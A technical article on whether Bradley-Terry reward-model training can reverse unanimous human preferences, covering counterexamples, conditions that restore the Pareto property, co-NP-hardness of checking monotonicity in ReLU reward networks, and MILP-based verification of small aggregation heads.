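The theorem applies to every loss function $\ell$ that falls below $\ell(0)$ somewhere and is either strictly convex or both convex and non-decreasing. For each such $\ell$, there are outputs and raters for which the best $\theta$ reverses a unanimous preference. The Bradley-Terry loss, $\ell(t)=\log(1+e^{t})$, meets these conditions, as do the hinge and exponential losses. The condition on $\ell(0)$ only excludes losses that $\theta=0$ already minimises, since every output would then tie.

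The same examples violate pairwise majority consistency. This standard requires that if the majority's preferences on all pairs fit together into one ranking, and some linear reward produces that ranking, then training returns it. The standard does not apply when the majority's preferences form a cycle.

The failure comes from the restriction to linear rewards. When every output can receive any score, Bradley-Terry training ranks outputs by Borda count, which respects unanimity. If every rater prefers $A$ to $B$, then any rater who prefers $B$ to a third output also prefers $A$ to it. So $A$ does at least as well as $B$ against every third output and wins every comparison with $B$, which gives it a higher Borda count. Halpern and colleagues explain that this argument fails once the scores share parameters, because a change that improves one comparison can then worsen another.

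### One rater and a limit on length

Hollender and Kraiczy show the mechanism with a single rater, so disagreement plays no part. Let the rater's direction be $(0.5,1)$ and the outputs $a=(1,0)$, $b=(0,0)$ and $c=(-0.1,0.1)$. The rater's scores are 0.5 for $a$, 0 for $b$ and 0.05 for $c$, so the ranking is $a$, $c$, $b$. The reward direction $\theta=(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ must have length one. The Bradley-Terry loss is

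$$\log\big(1+e^{-\theta_1}\big)+\log\big(1+e^{-(1.1\theta_1-0.1\theta_2)}\big)+\log\big(1+e^{-0.1(\theta_2-\theta_1)}\big),$$

with one term each for $a$ over $b$, $a$ over $c$ and $c$ over $b$. The reward puts $c$ above $b$ only if $\theta_2>\theta_1$. But $b$ and $c$ are so close together that the last term stays between 0.62 and 0.77 whatever the direction, while the other two terms drop considerably as $\theta$ turns towards $a$.

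| Reward direction | $a$ over $b$ | $a$ over $c$ | $c$ over $b$ | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater's own, (0.447, 0.894) | 0.494 | 0.512 | 0.671 | 1.677 |
| $b$ and $c$ tied, (0.707, 0.707) | 0.401 | 0.401 | 0.693 | 1.495 |
| Best fit, (0.998, 0.055) | 0.314 | 0.289 | 0.741 | 1.344 |

The best fit gives $a$ a reward of 0.998, $b$ a reward of 0 and $c$ a reward of −0.094, so it ranks $b$ above $c$ even though the only rater prefers $c$ to $b$. Compared with the rater's own direction, its loss is 0.07 higher on the reversed pair and 0.40 lower on the other two.

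The reversal depends on the length limit, which Hollender and Kraiczy compare to a budget. Without a limit, stretching any vector that ranks all three outputs correctly would push the loss towards zero. In this example, raising the limit from 1 to about 4.3 is enough for the best direction to rank every pair correctly.

With several raters, disagreement can replace an explicit limit. When raters split on a pair, the best-fitting gap between its two rewards is finite. For example, an 80/20 split gave a gap of 1.39. If the disputed comparisons span the embedding space, $\theta$ can't grow without bound in any direction.

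### Three raters and a near-duplicate

With Bradley-Terry loss in two dimensions, this failure requires at least four outputs. If three outputs don't lie on one line, a linear reward can give them any reward differences, so the loss behaves as if rewards were unrestricted. Hollender and Kraiczy note that adding a fourth output very close to one of the others is enough to produce the failure. The following example uses the design of their proof with rounder numbers.

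Suppose the two coordinates of an output are its scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. Two raters look only at helpfulness and one looks only at harmlessness. The outputs are

$$A=(0,0),\quad A'=(0.01,\,0.01),\quad B=(1,-2),\quad C=(4,-5).$$

The first two raters rank them $C$, $B$, $A'$, $A$, and the third ranks them $A'$, $A$, $B$, $C$. Everyone prefers $A'$ to $A$.

If we treat $A'$ as an exact copy of $A$, the loss is smallest when $A$ scores zero, $B$ scores 0.52 and $C$ scores 0.88. Only one pair of weights gives these rewards, about −0.28 for helpfulness and −0.40 for harmlessness. With these weights, $B$ gets $-0.28+0.80=0.52$ and $C$ gets $-1.12+2.00=0.88$. The reward increases with harm because the outputs the majority prefers on this list are also the more harmful ones.

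Moving $A'$ to its true position barely changes the solution. The weights become about −0.25 and −0.37, and $A'$ gets a reward of −0.006 while $A$ gets 0, although all three raters prefer $A'$. The majority's ranking is $C$, $B$, $A'$, $A$, which a linear reward could produce, so pairwise majority consistency fails too. Since the coordinates are rater scores, the fitted reward is a linear aggregation head, and it violates monotonicity because raising either score lowers the reward.

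The Borda counts are 0.67 for $C$, 0.56 for $B$ and $A'$, and 0.22 for $A$. A reward that could score each output separately would therefore put $A'$ level with $B$ and well above $A$. The linear reward can't separate $A'$ from $A$ without changing its scores for $B$ and $C$. If $A'$ beat $A$ by more than about 0.12 on both scores, the unanimous comparison would influence the fit enough to put $A'$ first.

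Ge and colleagues' construction has three outputs at $(2,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$ and a near-duplicate of each. The duplicate of $(0,0)$ is at $(-\varepsilon,\delta\varepsilon)$, with $\varepsilon$ small and $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The printed proof contains a slip, which Nasipuri and colleagues describe as an incorrect but correctable parameter. The proof gives one group of raters the direction $(1,1)$, which ranks $(0,0)$ above its duplicate, but the argument requires the opposite. The direction $(1,2/\delta)$ gives the required ranking, and the theorem stands.

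Distance also matters in language-model reward networks. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) analyses the size of the update that a comparison causes during Bradley-Terry training, which depends on the prediction error and on the distance between the two replies' embeddings. When two pairs have the same prediction error, the pair with closer embeddings causes a weaker update. Comparisons between similar replies therefore have less influence on the network, though this doesn't show that such networks reverse unanimous preferences.

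### Polynomials and small ReLU networks

A more flexible reward can still break unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for every loss function that is strictly convex, bounded below and differentiable with a positive slope at zero, which includes the Bradley-Terry loss. For polynomials of degree $d$, three raters, two dimensions and $d(d+1)+2$ outputs are enough to produce a failure, which means four outputs for degree 1 and 112 for degree 10.

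The proof makes the extra flexibility useless:

1. Put one output at the origin, treat its near-duplicate as an exact copy, and compute the rewards that minimise the loss when every output can have any score.
2. Place the other outputs on $d$ parallel lines, $d+1$ to a line, so that the simple function $-x-y$ takes exactly these ideal values.
3. Any other polynomial of degree $d$ with the same values would differ from $-x-y$ by a polynomial that is zero at $d+1$ points on each line and also at the origin. Only the zero polynomial fits, so $-x-y$ is the unique best reward.
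4. Move the duplicate from $(0,0)$ to $(\delta,\delta)$. All raters prefer it to the output at the origin, since they score outputs by $x$ or by $y$. For small $\delta$ the best polynomial stays close to $-x-y$ and gives the duplicate a lower reward.

Their result for ReLU networks covers those with one hidden layer of $d$ units, for any fixed $d\ge 2$, and weights between $-W$ and $W$ for a suitable finite $W$. Such a network has at most $d$ creases, where its slope changes. The construction uses enough outputs to force these creases away from the near-duplicate pair, so the network is linear around that pair and decreases in both raters' directions. The number of outputs grows roughly as the cube of the width, from 27 for width 2 to about 1.5 million for width 100.

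The theorem requires the network's size to be fixed before the list of outputs is chosen. For any given list, a large enough network can score each output separately and so respect every unanimous preference on that list, but this doesn't guarantee that it will do so for other outputs. The theorem proves failure for at least one weight limit, but not for all of them. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers of fixed architecture.

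### Conditions that restore the guarantee

The reward class, the labels and the choice of comparisons together determine whether training guarantees either standard.

| Training rule | Rewards | Data | Pareto property | Pairwise majority consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry on all votes | Unrestricted | Complete rankings | Yes | No |
| Bradley-Terry on all votes | Linear | Complete rankings | No | No |
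| Bradley-Terry on all votes | Linear | Uniform directions, equal lengths | Yes | No |
| Bradley-Terry on majority labels | Unrestricted | Complete rankings | Yes | Yes |
| Bradley-Terry on majority labels | Linear | Complete rankings | No | Yes |
| Copeland-based rule | Linear | Complete rankings, each from a linear rater | Yes | Yes |

Hollender and Kraiczy proved the guarantee for uniform data. They assume that the difference vectors $b-a$ between compared outputs $a$ and $b$ all have the same length and that their directions cover the sphere evenly. They also assume that every rater judges every direction and that at least two raters differ. Under these assumptions, the best linear reward has the Pareto property in every direction that all raters like, including directions that never occur between outputs on a particular list.

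The proof relies on symmetry. With data of this kind, a rater's contribution to the loss depends only on the length of $\theta$ and its angle to the rater's direction, and a smaller angle gives a smaller loss. Suppose $\theta$ gives a negative score to a direction $x$ that every rater likes. One can then tilt $\theta$ towards $x$, keeping its length, so that its angle to every rater's direction shrinks. This lowers the total loss, so the original $\theta$ was not the minimum.

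The lengths may also vary if they follow the same bounded distribution for every direction and every rater. If they depend on the direction, the guarantee can fail. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version stated axiomatic guarantees for data that uniformly cover the embedding space, but the revised paper gives a counterexample with uniform directions in which the lengths trace an ellipse and two groups of raters have nearly opposite views. Developers can make the lengths equal by dividing each difference vector by its length, which leaves the preferences of linear raters unchanged. Covering the directions is harder. An embedding with 4,096 entries needs at least 4,096 comparisons just to span the space, and the theorem describes a limit with infinitely many comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many would be enough in practice.

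Pairwise majority consistency fails even with uniform data, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable there. If 51% of the votes come from one direction and 49% from another, the property requires the reward to follow the 51% exactly, and a shift of two percentage points would flip the reward's direction. A developer might prefer a compromise that changes gradually.

Ge and colleagues replace loss minimisation with a version of the Copeland rule, which ranks each output by how many others it beats in majority comparisons. The Copeland ranking may not fit any linear reward, so their version builds a ranking from the top down. For each position, it picks the remaining output with the highest Copeland score that can go there under some $\theta$ consistent with the positions already filled and with every unanimous preference. A linear program can test each candidate, and ranking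 100 outputs takes at most 5,050 linear programs. This rule satisfies the Pareto property, pairwise majority consistency and winner monotonicity.

This method assumes that a linear reward could produce each rater's full ranking, which ensures that at least one acceptable ranking exists. Nasipuri and colleagues drop this assumption by letting individual rewards deviate from the linear formula. The method also requires knowing which preferences are unanimous and which output the majority prefers in each pair, and Ge and colleagues suggest estimating both from samples. Its Pareto guarantee covers only the outputs on the list. A $\theta$ that orders them correctly can still reverse a unanimous preference between two new outputs if their difference isn't a positive combination of differences the list constrains.

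The Copeland-based rule needs an explicit unanimity constraint. Without it, the rule uses only the direction of each majority, so it treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one. Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule that uses only majority directions fails the Pareto property. Their proof starts from majority preferences that form a consistent ranking no linear reward can produce, so the rule must reverse at least one of them. For each ranking the rule could output, some set of raters with the same majorities unanimously holds a preference that the ranking reverses.

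For unrestricted rewards, majority labels have the opposite effect. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) replace the votes on each pair with one label for the majority's choice and train with the Bradley-Terry loss. They prove that the reward ranks outputs by their number of majority wins, as Copeland does, and satisfies both standards. If everyone prefers $A$ to $B$, then $A$ beats $B$ and every output that $B$ beats, so it has more wins. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers already reduce votes to majority labels. But these developers' networks compute rewards from shared weights, so this theorem gives no guarantee for them either.

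Xiao and colleagues also consider data in which exactly one person judges each pair, which they regard as the usual case because a second opinion doubles the cost. Unrestricted Bradley-Terry training then satisfies pairwise majority consistency but not the Pareto property. For example, if three labels form a cycle, with $A$ over $B$, $B$ over $C$ and $C$ over $A$, training gives $A$, $B$ and $C$ equal rewards, although every recorded comparison of $A$ and $B$ favours $A$. This failure is mild because only one person compared $A$ and $B$.

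### Are the counterexamples contrived?

The proofs use outputs placed by hand, and no one has shown that real data sets look like this. But Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often produce many near-duplicates of one answer, which differ in wording, order or length and are harder to remove than exact copies. They expect preferences between these versions to be minor and idiosyncratic. That is probably true of most paraphrases, but two replies about a medicine can be identical except for the dose, and every rater may prefer the one with the correct dose.

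Even when a reversal is small, the negative weights behind it can cause much larger ones on new outputs. In the three-rater example, $A'$ loses to $A$ by 0.006, so training a chatbot on this reward with $\beta=10$ shifts the odds between the two replies by only about 6%. But a reply at $(1,1)$, clearly more helpful and more harmless than $A$, would get a reward of about −0.62, and training would cut its odds relative to $A$ by a factor of more than 400. If the raters had compared such a reply with $A$, the fit would have been different. The worst errors can therefore occur on kinds of output that the comparisons left out and that the chatbot may produce later.

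The theorems establish that bad cases exist but do not estimate how often they occur. They also assume fixed embeddings and an exact minimum, whereas developers often train the embedding along with the final layer and stop before the minimum. A network trained with ordinary Bradley-Terry loss may well have the Pareto property, and one trained under a rule that carries a guarantee may still lack it because the data were uneven or the run ended early.

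These failures and guarantees don't determine whether a particular network has the Pareto property, so a developer who needs to know has to check its weights. The linear reward in the three-rater example can immediately be seen to lack the property, because both of its weights on the rater scores are negative. In a larger embedding, the developer can run the linear program that looks for non-negative weights, which requires no information about training. For a ReLU network, the check has to cover every linear piece in the region.

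## Theorems about how hard the check is

Checking a large ReLU network one linear piece at a time can take very long. A better method might skip most of the pieces, but probably no method is efficient for every network, because deciding whether a ReLU network is monotonic is co-NP-complete. No efficient general method is known for any co-NP-complete problem.

### Quick to refute, slow to confirm

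A method counts as efficient here if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as the square or the cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Whether a network has a counterexample pair is an NP question, because anyone given the pair can run the network on both inputs and compare the rewards. Whether a network is monotonic is the opposite question and belongs to the class co-NP, in which every "no" has such a proof. Proving that a network is monotonic requires ruling out infinitely many pairs, and no known kind of proof for this is always short.

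A co-NP question is complete if one can translate every other co-NP question into it in polynomial time, so an efficient method for one complete question would solve all co-NP questions efficiently. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) note in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that no such method can exist unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP.

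### A list of active units as proof

The short proof of a violation is a list of which units are active at the two inputs. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, set out the argument for a single input. For monotonicity it applies to the product network:

1. Guess for every unit in both copies whether it is active.
2. Replace each active unit by its weighted sum and each inactive unit by zero. Both rewards are now linear formulas in $s$ and $s'$.
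3. Add inequalities that make the guess correct: the weighted sum is at least zero for an active unit and at most zero for an inactive one.
4. Add $s\le s'$ and the limits of the region, and minimise $f(s')-f(s)$. This is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

A negative minimum proves a violation. In the two-rater head from earlier, $f(s_1,s_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(s_1+s_2)-1.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s_1-s_2-0.5)$, the first unit's weighted sum is never negative on the unit square, so only the second unit matters. Guess that it is inactive at $s$ and active at $s'$. The linear program then minimises

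$$(0.75-0.5\,s'_1+2.5\,s'_2)-(s_1+s_2)$$

subject to $s_1-s_2\le 0.5$, $s'_1-s'_2\ge 0.5$ and $s\le s'$. It returns the worst pair already found by hand, $s=(0.5,0)$ and $s'=(1,0)$, with a drop of 0.25. If the guess is that the second unit is inactive at both inputs, the minimum is zero and there is no violation.

One successful guess refutes monotonicity, but proving monotonicity this way requires showing that every guess fails. For a head with $k$ units, there are up to $4^k$ guesses for the two copies.

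Wurm's 2026 paper derives the same result from a 1985 theorem by Eduardo Sontag about formulas built from addition and comparison of real numbers. Such a formula can describe a ReLU network's whole computation, and its length is proportional to the network's size. Checking any property of the form "for all inputs, this linear condition holds" is therefore in co-NP. The theorem allows both strict and non-strict inequalities, so it also covers the Pareto property. The result still holds when the raters are themselves ReLU networks, although the formula is longer.

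### From a logical formula to a reward network

The other half of the proof shows that checking monotonicity is at least as hard as 3SAT, a standard logic problem. A 3SAT formula has variables that are true or false, and a list of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". A solution makes every clause true. Deciding whether a formula has no solution is co-NP-complete.

Wurm's 2026 paper turns a formula with $m$ clauses into a ReLU network with one input $z_a$ for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false:

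1. For the literal $a$, compute $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_a-\tfrac12)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_a-1)$. This is 0 up to $z_a=\tfrac12$ and climbs to 1 at $z_a=1$. The literal "not $a$" gets the mirror image, so the two are never positive together.
2. For each clause, add the values of its three literals and cap the sum at 1.
3. Add the clause values to get $M(z)$. When all inputs are 0 or 1, $M(z)$ is the number of true clauses. For other inputs it is at most the number of clauses that are true after rounding each input to 0 or 1, so fractional inputs never beat whole ones.
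4. Compute $g(z)=\mathrm{ReLU}(M(z)-(m-1))$. If the formula has no solution, $M$ never exceeds $m-1$ and $g$ is zero everywhere. If it has a solution, $g$ equals 1 there.
5. Add one more input $t$ between 0 and 1, and output $h(z,t)=\mathrm{ReLU}(g(z)-t)$.

Where $g(z)=0$, the output is zero for every $t$, which counts as monotonic. Where $g(z)=c>0$, the output falls from $c$ at $t=0$ to zero at $t=c$. So $h$ is monotonic in $t$ exactly when $g$ is zero everywhere, which happens exactly when the formula has no solution.

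The two clauses "$a$" and "not $a$", each with its literal repeated three times, contradict each other, so $M$ is at most 1, $g$ is always zero and the network passes. Without the second clause, $z_a=1$ is a solution. At that solution $h=1-t$, which falls as $t$ rises, so the network fails. A formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses becomes a network with 603 units, and the translation takes time proportional to the formula's length. An efficient monotonicity checker could therefore be used to solve 3SAT efficiently.

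In $h$ only $t$ plays the part of a rater score, while the inputs $z$ stay fixed. A small change turns every input into a score and also covers the Pareto property:

$$f(z,t)=(12m+1)\sum_a z_a+t+2\,h(z,t).$$

The rate at which $g$ changes with any one $z_a$ is at most $6m$, so the first term makes $f$ increase with every $z_a$, whatever the formula. If $g$ is zero everywhere, $f$ is a sum of the scores with positive weights and has both properties. If $g(z)=c>0$ somewhere, then raising $t$ from 0 to $c$ lowers $f$ by $c$. This violates monotonicity and therefore, on a box, the Pareto property too. So both checks are co-NP-complete for aggregation heads.

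### Linear raters

The check is still co-NP-complete when the raters are linear. The condition $Vx\le Vy$ adds one linear inequality per rater to the linear program, so a list of active units is still a short proof of a violation. The check is also at least as hard as the one-coordinate check, which is a special case of it. Wurm (2025) first proved co-NP-completeness for this matrix form, using a network similar to $g$ but without the extra input $t$. That network is enough if the matrix can be all zeros, because then every pair counts as ordered and only constant networks pass. It isn't enough for the usual order on scores, because the one-clause formula "$a$" has a solution, so its network should fail the check, but $g$ rises with $z_a$ and is therefore monotonic. Adding the input $t$ fixes this.

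### Smooth activations

The proof by active units works because ReLU networks consist of linear pieces. Sigmoid and tanh units are curved, so fixing a pattern of active units no longer leaves a linear program. The relevant class is then ∃ℝ, the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It includes all of NP and is probably larger. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) lists finding an input with a forbidden output as ∃ℝ-hard for many common non-linear activations. Wurm's step from $g$ to $h$ works for any activation that can build a suitable $g$, including the usual sigmoid-type activations. Proving monotonicity is therefore ∀ℝ-hard for these activations, where ∀ℝ is to ∃ℝ as co-NP is to NP.

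No one knows whether an exact method exists for sigmoid and tanh networks. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, proved that one exists if and only if an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, comparison and the exponential function. Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether such an algorithm exists, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) still lists the question as open.

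The difficulty comes from requiring an exact answer. Isac and colleagues note that finding a forbidden output becomes NP-complete if the method is allowed to err by a small $\varepsilon$. A developer with a sigmoid head could therefore accept a proof that the reward never drops by more than, say, 0.001, or build the head from ReLUs instead.

### When the weights are unknown

So far the weights have been fixed and only the inputs have varied. A developer may want a broader guarantee, for instance that every network with nearly the same weights is monotonic. The constraints are then nonlinear, so the final step can no longer be a linear program.

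Wurm's 2026 paper isolates this effect in networks without ReLUs, where each unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs. With fixed weights, such a network is an affine function, so one linear program can verify it. If the weights can vary within given intervals, deciding whether some choice of weights produces a forbidden output is ∃ℝ-complete.

To see why, suppose the input is fixed at 1. An edge with weight $a$ then outputs $a$, and a second edge after it with weight $b$ outputs $ab$. If a separate edge from the input also has weight $b$, the network outputs $b$ as well. Linear conditions on the outputs can then require $a=2b$ and $ab=1$, which give $2b^2=1$, so $b$ must be irrational. A solvable linear program with rational data always has a rational solution of manageable length, but here no solution is rational, so one can't write out its digits as a proof.

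For ReLU networks, proving that every choice of weights within given intervals keeps the output safe is ∀ℝ-complete, even if the width of the intervals shrinks as any chosen power of the number of weights. The proofs rely on some weights appearing on two edges, as they do in convolutional networks. Wurm leaves open the case in which every weight appears only once.

A claim about all retrained networks is harder both to state and to check. It says that $r_\theta(s)\le r_\theta(s')$ for all $s\le s'$ and every weight vector $\theta$ that training could return. The loss determines which weight vectors qualify, and working out which ones do is already difficult. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) shows that deciding whether any weights bring the loss below a given level is ∃ℝ-complete. The Bradley-Terry loss also contains exponentials, so even for a ReLU network the claim can't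 be expressed with polynomial constraints alone. For networks with sigmoid units, Hankala, Hannula and colleagues proved in *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (2023) that whether any algorithm can decide the training problem depends on an open question about real numbers with exponentials.

A developer who relies on a solver has to run it again after each retraining. Guarantees that cover every retrained network come from arguments about the training rule, such as Hollender and Kraiczy's symmetry proof.

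### Rounding and random noise

The hard networks above use exact arithmetic and carefully chosen weights. They do not by themselves show whether the check is still hard on real computers, which round, or for weights learned in training.

Rounding doesn't make the check easier in general. Alsmann and colleagues prove that finding a violation of linear conditions remains NP-complete when the network computes with a limited number of bits. The hard formulas need only the weights and constants 0, ±½ and ±1, which almost any number format can store. Verification becomes much harder when the properties refer to individual bits and the number format is part of the input, which is how Alsmann and colleagues explain an earlier result that seemed to blame rounding itself. Checking monotonicity requires only linear comparisons, so it stays in co-NP.

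Noise is a more serious objection, because a tiny error in one weight of Wurm's construction can make $g$ slightly positive even when the formula has no solution, and then the network is no longer monotonic. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) studied a simpler property, an upper limit on the output, and added independent random noise with a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$ (about 0.0005) to every weight and bias. Even with this noise, no sound and complete verifier can have a polynomial expected running time for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently.

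The proof makes the gap between the two answers grow with the number of clauses $m$ in the formula. The highest output is at least $m/60$ above the limit when all clauses can be true together, and at least $m/60$ below it when at least a tenth of them must always fail. The noise usually has a smaller total effect than that, so it changes the answer with probability at most $e^{-m/8}$, or about 0.0003 for 64 clauses. Networks with one hidden layer are enough. Soltanalian doesn't extend the result to monotonicity and explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

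### Counting the pieces of a small head

All these theorems concern the hardest networks to check at each size. No one has shown that reward training produces networks like Wurm's, but no theorem rules this out. Some checks are clearly easy. For example, an ordinary embedding reward network almost certainly violates exact monotonicity, and solving a small linear program on the gradient at a single random embedding will usually show this. Worst-case hardness matters more for aggregation heads and for properties with margins, where there may be no violation to find.

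A small aggregation head allows a full check. In a head with one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off at a flat boundary, which for three raters is a plane. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, give the classical count of the regions that $m$ such boundaries create in $n$ dimensions when none of them line up in a special way:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{m}{i}.$$

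For 16 units and 3 raters this is $1+16+120+560=697$. Sixteen units have $2^{16}=65{,}536$ conceivable on-off patterns, but about 99% of them never occur.

On a box, the head is monotonic exactly when no slope is negative on any piece inside it, because a path of rising scores passes from piece to piece and the reward never jumps where pieces meet. The check therefore needs at most $697\times 3=2{,}091$ signs, with no need to compare the 485,809 pairs of pieces. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes this method, which moves from piece to piece, checks the signs and finds where monotonicity fails.

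The count rises steeply with the number of raters:

| Units in the hidden layer | Pieces with 3 raters | Pieces with 10 raters | Conceivable patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 697 | 58,651 | 65,536 |
| 32 | 5,489 | about 108 million | about 4.3 billion |
| 64 | 43,745 | about 184 billion | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

Ten inputs is a realistic number. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to combine scores from ten language-model judges into one preference score. The network explained 57.8% of the variance in simulated human ratings. An additive model, which sums a separate curve for each judge, explained 57.5%. Such a model is monotonic if and only if none of its curves ever falls, so by giving up 0.3 percentage points of explained variance, the developer could replace a search through the network's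 many pieces with ten one-dimensional checks.

For general networks, visiting every piece is close to the best possible method in the worst case. For a network with $d$ inputs, $\ell$ layers and at most $n$ units per hidden layer, this takes roughly $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ steps, which is polynomial in $n$ when the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that no method can substantially improve the exponent in general, assuming that 3SAT requires exponential time. The proofs cover questions such as whether the output is ever positive, but not monotonicity itself.

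When the input is a long embedding, the number of ReLUs is a better guide to the difficulty of the check than the length of the input. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) identifies the number of ReLUs as the source of the hardness. A network with 16 ReLUs has at most 65,536 activation patterns, even if its input has 4,096 entries.

Trained deep networks seem to have far fewer pieces than the maximum. Hanin and Rolnick counted the pieces on two-dimensional slices through the input space of image classifiers. Before training, the count was about half the square of the number of units (1,800 for three layers of 20 units), and it changed little during training. They did not test reward networks, and a count on a two-dimensional slice doesn't give the number of pieces in a ten-dimensional input space.

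Enumeration is also used for other co-NP-complete properties. *Hyperlyve* (2026) certifies that a ReLU network is positive everywhere except at one point, a condition for proving that a controlled machine is stable. Finding the pieces takes most of the effort, and checking the condition on them takes comparatively little. A verifier for larger heads therefore has to rule out many pieces at once without listing them.

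## Solver proofs on trained networks: methods, results and run times

A solver can prove that a trained network is monotonic without checking each of its linear pieces separately. It takes the weights as constraints, searches for inputs that violate the property, and discards many pieces at once when a single calculation rules out a violation in all of them. The solver can check monotonicity exactly either by searching for a pair of inputs that violates it or by finding the lowest slope of the reward with respect to each rater's score.

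### A ReLU as constraints

Let $t$ be a unit's weighted sum and $y=\max(0,t)$ its output. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides formulas that combine logic with arithmetic, so the unit can be encoded as two implications: if $t>0$ then $y=t$, and if $t\le 0$ then $y=0$. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* uses this encoding.

*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* instead uses a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unit gets a switch $z$ that is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is inactive. If $t$ always lies between $l$ and $u$ over the region, the constraints are

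$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge t,\qquad y\le u\,z,\qquad y\le t-l\,(1-z),\qquad z\in\{0,1\}.$$

With $z=1$, the second and fourth constraints force $y=t$. With $z=0$, the first and third force $y=0$.

When the inputs range over a box, one line of arithmetic gives the limits $l$ and $u$ for each first-layer unit. In the two-rater head from earlier, $f=\mathrm{ReLU}(s_1+s_2)-1.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s_1-s_2-0.5)$, the first unit needs no switch because $s_1+s_2$ is never negative on the unit square. The second unit's input, $t=s_1-s_2-0.5$, lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so the constraints on its output $y$ and switch $z$ include $y\le 0.5z$ and $y\le t+1.5(1-z)$.

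### Searching for a counterexample pair

To search for a pair that violates monotonicity, a developer encodes the product network and minimizes $f(s')-f(s)$ subject to $s\le s'$. Only one unit of the two-rater head needs a switch, so the product network has two switches, one per copy. The minimum is −0.25, at the pair $(0.5,0)$ and $(1,0)$ already found by hand. With a coefficient of 0.5 instead of 1.5, the minimum is zero and the head is monotonic.

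MILP solvers reach such answers by branch and bound. The solver first lets each switch take any value from 0 to 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program whose minimum is never higher than the true one. For the head with coefficient 0.5, this program returns −0.1875 at $s=s'=(0.5,0)$. This violation is spurious, because two identical inputs have the same reward. The solver then creates two branches, one with a switch set to 0 and the other with it set to 1, and recalculates the bound on each. Once both switches are set, the minimum is zero in all four cases, which completes the proof. In a larger network, the bound on a branch is often nonnegative while most of its switches are still free, and the solver can then skip every combination of those switches.

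A solver that runs out of time still returns a valid lower bound. If that bound is −0.01, no pair in the region has a drop larger than 0.01.

A narrower search fixes one input and looks only for a second input that violates monotonicity when paired with it. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* gives an example from COMPAS, a data set on people arrested in Florida, where the network predicts who will reoffend and four features of the criminal record should only raise the risk. For one person, the predicted risk rose with each of the four features when the others stayed fixed. But the solver found a second record, no higher on any of the four and identical elsewhere, with a higher predicted risk. When the input domain is a box, any violation implies that changing a single feature also violates monotonicity somewhere in the box, but that change may start from a different record. Plots of one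 feature at a time around a few real cases can therefore show no violation even when the network isn't monotonic.

### Finding the lowest slope

The other method needs only one copy of the network. In a head with one hidden layer, let $a_i$ be the output weight of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ its weight on rater $j$'s score. The slope of the reward in that score is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_j}=\sum_i a_i\,w_{ij}\,z_i,$$

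and the switches only have to match the signs of the weighted sums:

$$t_i\le u_i\,z_i,\qquad t_i\ge l_i\,(1-z_i),\qquad z_i\in\{0,1\}.$$

Minimising this slope over the region is again a MILP, with one program per rater. If no minimum is negative, the head is monotonic.

For the two-rater head, the slope in $s_1$ is $1-1.5z$, where $z$ is the switch of the unit that compares the two scores. The solver can set $z=1$ at any point where $s_1$ exceeds $s_2$ by at least 0.5, such as $(0.8,0.1)$, so the minimum slope is −0.5 and the head fails the monotonicity check. Replacing the coefficient 1.5 with 0.5 gives a second head whose slope in $s_1$ is $1-0.5z$, which is at least 0.5. The slope in $s_2$ is at least 1 for both heads. The second head therefore has positive slopes in both scores, and the solver certifies it.

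The certified head also has the Pareto property. On a box, if no slope is negative and the slope in at least one rater's score has a positive minimum, raising every score raises the reward. The same programs can therefore prove both properties.

A network is monotonic if the weights along every path from a score to the output multiply to a non-negative number. Checking this requires no solver, but a monotonic network can fail the test. The certified head fails it because the path from $s_1$ through the comparing unit has weight $1\times(-0.5)$. Trained networks fail it too. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* counts the paths in four certified networks. The largest had 42,972 negative paths out of 100,000, and the smallest had 47 out of 160.

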